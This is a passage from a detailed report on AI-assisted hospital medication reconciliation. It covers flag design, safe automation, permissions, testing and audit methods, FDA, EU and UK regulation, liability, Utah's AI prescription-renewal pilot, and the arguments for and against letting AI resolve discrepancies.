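- a deadline that reflects the harm a wrong answer could do in either direction
- no preferred answer and no pre-ticked action.

Here are three ways to present the sertraline discrepancy.

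| Version | Wording | Buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral flag | "Sertraline. GP record, 3 March: 50 mg daily. Pharmacy, 20 April: 28 tablets of 50 mg collected. Hospital orders, 2 May: none. No reason found in the admission notes. Patient not yet asked. Ask the patient and the admitting doctor by 10 am on 3 May." | "Order", "Keep off" and "Find out more", all the same size |
| Leading flag | "Sertraline omitted on admission. Patient takes 50 mg daily. Sudden withdrawal can cause symptoms. Please confirm that this was intentional." | "Order", highlighted, and "Dismiss" |
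| Recommendation | "Restart sertraline 50 mg daily." | "Sign", under a completed order |

The neutral version is accurate whether the doctor forgot the drug or held it deliberately. Nothing in the leading version is obviously false, but it pushes the doctor towards ordering the drug. "Omitted" suggests a slip, and "takes" treats collecting the drug as proof of taking it. The leading version also warns about withdrawal but not about low sodium, and a doctor who disagrees has to press "Dismiss", which makes a considered decision look careless.

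The recommendation includes none of the evidence. A doctor covering the ward at night who had not seen the sodium result could sign the order in seconds and make the problem worse.

If the doctor had forgotten sertraline, the recommendation would have been right and would have saved two conversations. Clinicians in the crisis-line experiment also followed flags less closely than recommendations. A neutral flag therefore needs a named person responsible for it and a deadline, or people may ignore it.

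The person to ask depends on which sources differ. The hospital has ordered atorvastatin, but the patient has not collected any for a year, so the patient is the obvious person to ask. For bisoprolol, the reviewer could look at the box the patient brought in and then phone the GP about the dose. Simple rules can suggest whom to contact, and a bad suggestion leads to an unnecessary phone call rather than a wrong dose.

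### What can safely be automatic

A step is a good candidate for automation if the software can check it against a fixed reference, the answer does not depend on the patient's circumstances, and a person can easily undo it. Several steps in reconciliation meet this standard:

- treating a brand name and its generic equivalent as the same drug
- converting units, and recognising that "one in the morning and one at night" means twice a day
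- adding up tablets of different strengths, with the separate entries still visible
- merging two copies of the same record
- retrying a source that failed to load
- sending reminders and passing overdue flags to the next person on the list.

A change of brand can matter for some drugs. Patients taking tacrolimus, which prevents transplant rejection, should generally stay on the same brand because products can differ in how much of the drug reaches the blood. Similar caution applies to lithium and some epilepsy drugs. A pharmacist should maintain a list of these drugs, and the software should flag a change of brand for any drug on it.

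The software should log each automatic step, including the original entries, the rule it applied, the result and the software version. The log matters most for matches, because the software raises no flag when it wrongly matches two entries. A pharmacist can use the log to check a random sample each month, and to find every affected patient if a rule turns out to be wrong.

### Permissions, sources and deadlines

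The system should be able to read orders but not edit them. The hospital should enforce this through the access rights of the system's account, since an instruction in a language model's prompt is much weaker protection. The ramipril error in the NHS study, for example, happened despite a warning in the model's instructions. The system needs write access only to its own worklist and log, and it should not be able to mark a flag as resolved.

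The screen should list every source, including any that failed to load, and show when the software last read each one and whether anyone has asked the patient yet. This would help whoever takes over the case. The second MARQUIS project, which coached hospitals in reconciliation, advised them to document the sources of a medication history and how good the history was.

Some discrepancies cannot wait for a routine review. People with Parkinson's disease who miss levodopa can lose the ability to move or swallow, and people with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. Missed doses of epilepsy drugs or long-term steroids can also be dangerous. For these medicines, the review deadline should depend on when the next dose is due. If the software finds at noon that levodopa is missing from the orders and the patient's next dose is at 2 pm, the reviewer has two hours.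 NICE's general limit of 24 hours would allow the patient to miss several doses.

If the deadline passes, the software should contact someone more senior. It should not order the drug or close the flag, because a missed deadline is not evidence of what the patient needs. Each hospital will have to set its own list of urgent medicines and escalation times, then adjust them if staff regularly miss the deadlines.

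### Substitutions that a protocol already covers

Hospitals often stock only one of several similar drugs. A written protocol may, for example, allow pharmacists to replace esomeprazole with an equivalent dose of omeprazole without phoning the doctor each time. This authority varies by country and workplace.

The software can recognise that a pair of drugs fits the protocol and display the relevant rule. The pharmacist should check for exclusions, such as an earlier bad reaction to omeprazole, before making the substitution. After the pharmacist signs, the software can attach "substituted under protocol" to the entry, so that colleagues can see the discrepancy is intentional and documented and don't investigate it again.

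The substitution needs a second check at discharge. If the hospital sends the patient home with omeprazole and nobody mentions the esomeprazole the patient already has at home, the patient may take both. The software should therefore flag every substitution again when the doctor writes the discharge list.

### Admission, discharge and community pharmacy

The steps stay the same in each setting, but the lists and the people to ask change.

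| Setting | Lists to compare | Usually the best person to ask | The flag can close when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Best possible medication history and admission orders | Patient or carer, then admitting doctor | The orders match the decision and the record gives the reason |
| Discharge | Medication history, final ward orders and discharge list | Discharging doctor | The patient, GP and pharmacy have the same list and reasons |
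| Community pharmacy | Discharge list, earlier dispensing and new prescription | Patient, then GP or hospital | The prescriber has answered and the pharmacy record is correct |

At admission, the best improvement is to take the medication history before anyone writes orders. Pevnick, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving admission medication reconciliation with pharmacists or pharmacy technicians*, tested this by randomising 306 medically complex patients in a Los Angeles emergency department to usual care alone or usual care plus a history taken by a pharmacist or a supervised technician. The pharmacists and technicians interviewed patients and families, looked at pill bottles, and in most cases contacted pharmacies or other sources until they had settled the open questions.

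| Average per patient | Usual care | Pharmacist | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the medication history | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Resulting errors in the admission orders | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pharmacists who checked the histories knew which group each patient was in, and they started from the history already on file. They may therefore have missed a colleague's errors, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The trial was too small to show whether the histories improved patients' health.

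The technicians' results suggest a possible model for AI. The technicians gathered the information and presented it to a pharmacist, who decided whether it needed more work and entered it in the record. Software could prepare a draft for a pharmacist to check in the same way. But the technicians also talked to patients and made phone calls, so software that only reads records would not do the same job.

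At discharge, the software has to compare three lists, because a drug can drop off during the stay or when the doctor writes the final list. The reviewer should account for every hold and substitution before the patient leaves, while the doctors who made those decisions are still easy to reach. Drug Topics (2026) reports a randomised trial at one hospital in which pharmacist-led reconciliation and counselling at discharge significantly reduced unintended discrepancies among orthopaedic surgery patients. In the larger 2026 trial, the pharmacists' work took a median of 67 minutes per hospitalisation, cost an estimated $101, and did not reduce hospital use overall. Software that saved some of that time could be useful even if it had no effect on readmissions.

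A community pharmacist can usually talk to the patient at the counter but cannot read the hospital's notes. If a GP's repeat prescription for sertraline arrives a week after discharge and the hospital letter lists a different antidepressant, the flag should show both documents and their dates. The pharmacist can ask what the hospital told the patient and what the patient has been taking, then call the GP before supplying the sertraline. A pharmacist who can't reach the GP needs a hospital contact, so the discharge letter should include a phone number that someone answers.

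### What improved reconciliation without AI?

The most extensive evidence on changing a hospital's whole process comes from two North American projects called MARQUIS. In both, experienced physicians coached hospitals that were adopting measures from a toolkit, such as training staff to take medication histories, hiring pharmacy technicians, clarifying roles and improving electronic records.

The second project ran at 18 hospitals from 2016 to 2018. *Implementation of a Medication Reconciliation Toolkit to Improve Patient Safety (MARQUIS2)* (Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues, 2024) reports that unintentional discrepancies fell from 2.85 to 0.98 per patient. After adjustment for the existing trend, the rate fell by a further 5% a month. Over a year, that would leave it about 46% below the level expected from the trend alone (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46).

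The project had no randomised control group, and the organisers chose the hospitals from 72 applicants, partly for their commitment to the work. The researchers also counted discrepancies without judging which could do harm. They argue that total and potentially harmful discrepancies tend to fall together, but in the first MARQUIS project the total fell while potentially harmful discrepancies showed no clear decline beyond the existing trend. MARQUIS is therefore good evidence that hospitals can make their lists more accurate, but weaker evidence that doing so prevents injuries.

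In *Effects of a refined evidence-based toolkit and mentored implementation on medication reconciliation*, Schnipper, Reyes Nieva and colleagues (2021) count 17 toolkit measures that change the hospital's system and six that help a patient directly. Direct help included having a trained person take the patient's history or reconcile the discharge list.

| Period | Discrepancies per patient without direct help | With direct help |
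|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 6 | 2.34 | 1.36 |
| Months 7 to 12 | 2.36 | 1.25 |
| Months 13 to 18 | 2.69 | 0.93 |

Patients who received no direct help gained little from the system changes. Those who received help may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, such as being easier to interview. But the gap between the two groups widened as hospitals adopted more system changes, which suggests that better systems made the trained staff more effective. When the researchers later examined each measure separately, most system changes were associated with modest reductions, while a history taken by a trained clinician in the emergency department was associated with a 60% reduction.

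AI software is a system change of this kind. MARQUIS gives reason to expect a benefit if the software frees a pharmacist to interview more patients, but discrepancies could increase if the hospital installs it and cuts the interviews. New technology can also disrupt the work temporarily. In the first project, discrepancies rose at both hospitals that installed a new electronic health record.

It is hard to tell which parts of the toolkit mattered most, because each hospital chose which ones to adopt. According to *Implementation strategies in the context of medication reconciliation*, the hospitals in the second project adopted from 1 to 15 of the 17 system measures.

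| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Trained staff take the history before orders | Randomised trial: fewer errors in histories and orders |
| Pharmacists reconcile the list at discharge | Randomised trials: fewer discrepancies, no overall fall in hospital use |
| Hospital defines roles and trains or hires staff | Non-randomised studies: fewer discrepancies |
| Software displays the lists side by side | Small experiment: faster work and fewer serious errors |
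| Flags use neutral wording | Inferred from an experiment on a different task |
| Named owners, deadlines, read-only access and logs for AI flags | Inferred, with no trial of the combination |

### Testing the system before anyone relies on it

A hospital can start by testing the AI on copies of old records with known discrepancies planted in them. Copies are essential because staff might act on an error planted in a live record. The test set should cover missing drugs, wrong doses, confusing abbreviations and tapers. It should also include differences that need no flag, such as a brand name in one list and its generic name in another, and cases in which a source fails to load.

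Even if a system detects all *n* planted discrepancies, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 discrepancies and 1% for 300. The hospital should calculate this limit separately for each important type of discrepancy, because detecting 300 easy omissions doesn't show how well the system detects discrepancies in tapers.

The hospital next tests the reviewers with practice cases in which some of the outputs are deliberately wrong, with a missing flag, an entry from the wrong date or an unjustified "probable omission". It counts how often the reviewers accept these mistakes. Suppose they accept 30% of the wrong outputs, but make the same mistakes in only 10% of cases when they see the lists alone. Seeing the wrong output then adds about 20 percentage points to their error rate. Reviewers should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not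 which cases contain the errors.

After that, the system can run silently for a few weeks on current patients while staff reconcile as usual. A pharmacist outside the ward team should check urgent flags during this period, because it would be wrong to leave a real danger unreported for the sake of the test.

### Monitoring it afterwards

Someone has to examine patients with no flags to find what the system misses, because checking only the flags can show how many are false but not which discrepancies went unflagged. The MARQUIS study's method would work well here. Each hospital drew a random sample of up to 22 patients a month, about one per weekday. A study pharmacist took a fresh medication history from all available sources, then compared it with the orders. To find out whether each difference was intentional, the pharmacist searched the notes and, if necessary, asked the medical team.

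Suppose a hospital has 700 unflagged patients a month and audits 22 of them. After six months it has audited 132 and found that the system missed an important discrepancy in four of them (3%). That suggests about 21 such patients a month, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be from about 6 to 53. The audit would detect a serious failure but could take a year or more to reveal a small decline, so the hospital should also repeat the planted tests after every change of model, drug vocabulary or record system.

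The hospital should measure time to closure from the first flag until every list is correct. An average can hide the dangerous cases, so it should also report how many urgent flags staff resolved before the next dose and how many remain open after a week. Fast closure is easy to fake, and Schnipper and colleagues mention reports of hospitals that ticked a box to show they had reconciled a patient's medicines without making care any safer. The hospital should therefore check a sample of closed flags to see whether the reviewer spoke to anyone and whether the recorded reason makes sense.

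Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI, the Joint Commission (2025) lists ongoing quality monitoring and voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events among seven elements of responsible use. ECRI (2026), an American patient safety nonprofit, has collected reports of faulty medical devices through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972. In August 2026, it opened the free, confidential network to reports of suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they also alert manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

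A useful report of a reconciliation error would include the software's output, the sources it had read, its version, and what the reviewer did next. ECRI could notice the same false match between two insulins at five hospitals, whereas a single hospital might dismiss it as a fluke.

Voluntary reports can't show how common errors are, because they include only the errors people notice and choose to report. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, and found that 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey was small and covered every kind of medical AI, but the share who were unsure suggests that many organisations have no reliable way to detect these errors.

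Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is recruiting American hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI told buyers to decide how they would notice a device failing and who would have the authority to switch it off. For a reconciliation system, that person should be reachable at night, and the wards should practise reconciling by hand so that they can manage when the software is off.

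## Who may resolve a discrepancy, and could an AI be allowed to?

Resolving a discrepancy often means changing a prescription, which only certain professionals may do in the US and the UK. They include doctors and, with the right qualifications, nurses and some others. Pharmacists find many discrepancies, but what they may do about them depends on where they work and how large the change is.

| What the pharmacist wants to do | United States | United Kingdom |
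|---|---|---|
| Supply a generic in place of a brand | Usually yes, under state law | Usually yes in hospitals, under local policy; usually no in community pharmacies if the prescription names a brand |
| Supply more of a long-term medicine when the prescriber is out of reach | Yes in most states, within limits | Yes, within limits, if a prescriber has ordered it before |
| Change a dose or swap a drug under a protocol | Yes, if an agreement with a doctor or a hospital protocol covers it | Yes, if a hospital policy or national shortage protocol covers it |
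| Start, stop or change a medicine on their own judgement | Rarely | Only if the pharmacist is also a qualified prescriber, and within their competence |

For anything else, the pharmacist has to contact the prescriber. The American rules in the second row are quite permissive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites a review that found most states allow an emergency refill after a good-faith effort to reach the prescriber. In Utah, the pharmacist can supply 30 days of a non-controlled medicine or the quantity last dispensed.

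A person can have the legal authority to resolve a discrepancy without knowing the facts needed to resolve it. A British pharmacist who is a qualified prescriber could lawfully restart the invented patient's apixaban, but would still need to find out why the hospital had not ordered it.

Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. An AI system could therefore change prescriptions only if a professional approved each change, or if the law were waived or changed.

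### When is decision support a medical device in the US?

A separate set of rules determines which software a company can sell without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
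2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that compares medication lists for a pharmacist should easily meet the first two criteria. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

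FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. FDA issued it on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version. Its examples of software that can meet the third criterion include software that provides warnings about drug interactions and allergies, notifications from medication reconciliation, or lists of treatment options, even ranked ones. The interaction warnings must rely on current drug labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources.

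Software fails the third criterion if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion. This means the software is still legally a device, but FDA does not plan to enforce device requirements, such as clearance before sale.

In the previous version, from 2022, FDA treated software that offered a single solution as a device, without this concession. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA could have decided that a single recommendation meets the criterion. It chose enforcement discretion instead, so it can withdraw the concession later.

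According to National Law Review, it is unclear how FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors can often choose between several reasonable antibiotics, so FDA may be interpreting the condition leniently.

For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers identify the information the software needs, describe how they built and validated the software, and show the user any missing or corrupted data. Developers would be following the last recommendation if their reconciliation screen named any source that failed to load. FDA also considers automation bias. It says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning.

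### Applying the criteria to apixaban

Suppose an American hospital buys software that finds apixaban on a patient's home medication list but not in the orders. The table shows how three possible messages would likely be treated, assuming the reviewer can see the evidence behind each one.

| Message | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "On the home list, not in the hospital orders" | Not a device | FDA gives reconciliation notifications as an example of exempt software |
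| "Order, keep off, or find out more" | Not a device | FDA accepts lists of options |
| "Resume apixaban" | A device, possibly with enforcement discretion | It names a single treatment, and other options may be appropriate |

The third message is the hard one. If the doctor may have held apixaban because of a bleed, restarting it is not the only appropriate option, and the concession should not apply. The developer might argue that a patient with a high stroke risk and no recorded bleeding should clearly be on an anticoagulant, but the lack of a recorded reason for holding the drug is weak evidence that there was none, because doctors often leave reasons out.

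For an urgent drug such as levodopa, a message to restart it within two hours would probably also fail the fourth criterion, because it supports a time-sensitive decision. A message stating that levodopa is missing and the next dose is due at 2 pm is more likely to stay exempt.

FDA's exemption can cover software that recommends an action, not only software that flags a problem. A ranked list with "order apixaban" at the top can be exempt, although the ranking favours one answer. FDA also gives the example of an alert that identifies a redundant test order and advises the doctor to discontinue it. By analogy, a developer might claim the exemption for an alert that advised stopping a duplicate medicine. In the NHS study, the system gave that advice about two ramipril tablets that the patient was meant to take together.

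An exemption is therefore not evidence that software is safe. The criteria concern the software's purpose, its inputs and what it shows the user, and they set no minimum accuracy. FDA recommends describing the results of validation studies, but a developer could do so even if the results were poor. The fourth criterion is also based on the assumption that people who can check a recommendation will not rely primarily on it, but in the Pakistani trial, even physicians trained in AI did much worse when some of the advice was wrong.

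### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU is stricter about software that interprets a patient's medicines. In 2017 its Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that only stores, transmits or searches records is usually not a device. Software that simply compares two medication lists might also fall outside the rules, but software that recommends resuming apixaban would almost certainly be regulated as a device.

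The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. For example, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the existing device rules still apply.

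The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission of clinicians, AI specialists and others to advise on reform. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission found that many developers declare their own AI products to be class I, the lowest risk class. Regulators therefore know little about these products' risks and benefits, and the commission thinks some may need more than self-registration.

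The commission also recommended staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by showing that it performs safely in real use. For reconciliation, a regulator could let a product flag discrepancies first and recommend changes only after it had proved reliable. The commission also called for continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers.

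The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This does not change the law by itself, so a reconciliation product on sale now still falls under the existing rules.

Professional guidance favours keeping a person in charge. Responding to the commission's report, Tase Oputu of the Royal College of Pharmacy called it essential that AI "supports, rather than replaces, professional judgement". The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI concentrate on how organisations should manage AI. Their seven elements cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital that followed all seven would still have to decide which AI outputs may contain a recommendation.

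### Who is liable for accepting a wrong recommendation?

Suppose the admitting doctor at an English hospital withholds a patient's apixaban because of a suspected bleed. Another doctor then signs a pre-filled order to resume it, and the patient bleeds badly. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), an account of a legal statement published that July, explains that the AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality. The patient's claim would most likely be against the NHS trust that runs the hospital.

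The court would first ask whether the doctor was negligent. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support the decision. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, expects disputes about whether clinicians applied their own judgement, followed their training and took account of the system's known limitations. A doctor who restarted an anticoagulant after a fall without reading the notes or asking the colleague who admitted the patient would struggle to defend the decision.

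The patient must also prove that the negligence probably caused the harm, which here depends on what would have happened if the doctor had asked. If the admitting doctor would have explained the hold, apixaban would probably have remained on hold. If nobody could have explained why the drug was missing, a careful doctor might also have restarted it, and the claim could fail.

The trust is liable for its employees' negligence and owes patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate. Clyde & Co therefore think the trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the software was defective. It may be able to recover money from the developer, particularly if the purchase contract provides for that.

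The patient has a weaker claim if the doctor relied on the software reasonably. The defence would then argue that nobody at the hospital was negligent. The patient might have to pursue the developer instead, and could be left with nobody to claim against. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not fit software sold without a physical product, though the Law Commission plans to review this. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

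Refusing to use AI may also become a legal risk. The legal statement gives the example of a radiologist who ignores an effective system for finding tumours. The same reasoning could apply to a pharmacist who ignores a reliable tool for flagging discrepancies, though no tool yet has that kind of evidence.

American malpractice law varies by state, but its standard is also whether the clinician acted as a competent colleague would. An FDA exemption does not change this. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that liability remains a key issue whether or not a product needs FDA review.

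These rules rely heavily on the reviewer. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that the National Commission recognised the risk of clinicians becoming a "liability sink", taking the blame for risks they cannot realistically manage. A pharmacist with two minutes to review each recommendation is in roughly that position. Contracts that assign specific responsibilities to developers and hospitals would help, as would giving reviewers enough time.

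NHS Resolution advises keeping a record of the reasons for following or overriding an AI recommendation. A hospital should ask for a reason in both cases, because accepting a recommendation becomes the easier choice if reviewers have to explain only their disagreements.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

The clearest example of AI taking over a prescribing task is in Utah, which can temporarily waive laws for companies testing AI products. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from Doctronic to renew a prescription. The pilot covers about 190 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

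The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system to renew a medicine that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system cannot start a new medicine or change a treatment plan. The list of eligible medicines excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

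In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The company will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in the first phase seven months after its launch.

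The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians agreed with 69% of the decisions not to renew and considered the other 31% too cautious.

In every 1,000 requests, the system would therefore recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would approve 655 of these and question 65. The second would approve about 43 of the 65, leaving about 22 that neither approved. The 97% approval rate is generous because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

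The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. They could spot a poor decision based on that information, but not a fact the AI had failed to collect. The state has begun an independent review.

After about three months, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the reported disagreements between its system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system. The lack of serious incidents is encouraging but weak evidence. Physicians were still checking every renewal, and even if none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2% (3/250).

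Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and called for a halt in spring 2026. Perrone reports that 11 board members cited the risk of automatically renewing medicines with side effects or interactions, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the pilot was a doctor. The Office has since formed a joint working group with the board.

Apixaban is on Doctronic's list, and the Office's memorandum shows how difficult it is to renew safely. The system relies on dispensing records, which may still show a prescription as active after a hospital or specialist has stopped the drug. In May the Office proposed that the chatbot ask about bleeding, possible signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures before each apixaban renewal. A yes to any of these questions would send the request to a physician. The first renewal would last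 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days, then have a physician's review twice a year.

These are sensible precautions, but a patient whose specialist had stopped apixaban could still pass the screening if they had misunderstood the specialist's instructions and asked for more of the drug. The Office considered requiring access to the patient's full health record, which might have revealed the mistake. It decided instead that the system should encourage patients to share their records, because a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

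Even a successful pilot would provide little evidence about reconciliation, because renewing a prescription continues an existing treatment and doesn't involve choosing between conflicting records, as resolving a discrepancy does. Utah's agreement would forbid most of the choices the invented patient needs, such as changing the bisoprolol dose.

### Should AI be allowed to resolve some discrepancies?

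Supporters of delegation can point out that people often do the job badly. In the HSSIB case, staff left a man without apixaban for 10 days and never restarted it as intended. The Australian panel barely agreed on which discrepancies were intentional. Many hospitals cannot give every patient a full reconciliation, so the realistic alternative to AI may be that nobody resolves the discrepancy. Tabja Bortesi and colleagues want AI to recommend resolutions partly because clinicians are inconsistent, but they would still have people verify the output.

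Utah's Office makes a similar argument about renewals. It notes that busy clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and that holding AI to a higher standard could deny patients treatment. This is a fair point, since AI should be compared with ordinary care rather than ideal care. However, the Office admits that the chatbot lacks safeguards found in other settings, where a pharmacist may know the patient or an emergency doctor can examine them.

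Models are also improving, and software can work at night, apply a rule to every patient and log each decision. But a language model isn't guaranteed to be consistent. The system in the NHS study gave answers of very different quality when researchers reran it on the same record.

Opponents can reply that a better model still lacks facts that nobody recorded. In the earlier apixaban example, acting without asking required more than 95% certainty, and even a perfect search of the notes fell short of that. Software that handled split doses of ramipril incorrectly would also repeat the mistake in every hospital that used it, whereas a doctor who made the same mistake would put only their own patients at risk. But a developer can correct the software everywhere at once if someone notices the mistake.

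Wrong decisions become harder to notice as staff review fewer decisions. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a month and five are wrong. If staff check a random 10%, they will on average see one wrong decision every two months and miss the other nine.

Delegation would also leave a gap in responsibility, and someone would have to accept liability for an autonomous system. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, will assist with cases involving AI only if a human remains the decision maker. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals in the pilot. That seems a reasonable minimum, since a company that wants its software to make clinical decisions should be as liable for them as a clinician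 would be.

One study could provide much of the evidence both sides need. The AI would record how it would resolve each discrepancy, without showing anyone. Staff would then resolve the same discrepancies by asking patients and prescribers, and the researchers would compare the AI's resolutions with the staff's for each type of drug and discrepancy.

Supporters of letting an AI resolve discrepancies would need to show that its wrong resolutions were rare enough, given the harm they could do. Sixty error-free recommendations to resume apixaban would put the error rate for that decision below about 5%. Showing that no more than one patient in 1,000 is seriously harmed would take about 3,000 patients with no serious harm. A randomised trial would then have to show that patients did at least as well when the AI resolved discrepancies as they did under ordinary care, with its delays and mistakes.

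Opponents of letting an AI resolve discrepancies would need to show that phoning people to ask about them often reverses what the AI would have done. That would be a strong reason to keep requiring the calls, but if they almost never changed the decision for some type of discrepancy, requiring them would waste time that staff could use for harder cases. Opponents would also need to show that reviewers in ordinary practice make the calls, because a reviewer who approves everything with a click adds little protection.

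If regulators allow some delegation, substitutions under an existing protocol are a better place to start than anticoagulants. When a hospital replaces esomeprazole with omeprazole, the reason for the difference is known and a mistake is usually easy to reverse. A doctor or hospital has already approved the rule, so the AI would only have to recognise when it applies and when a patient is an exception.
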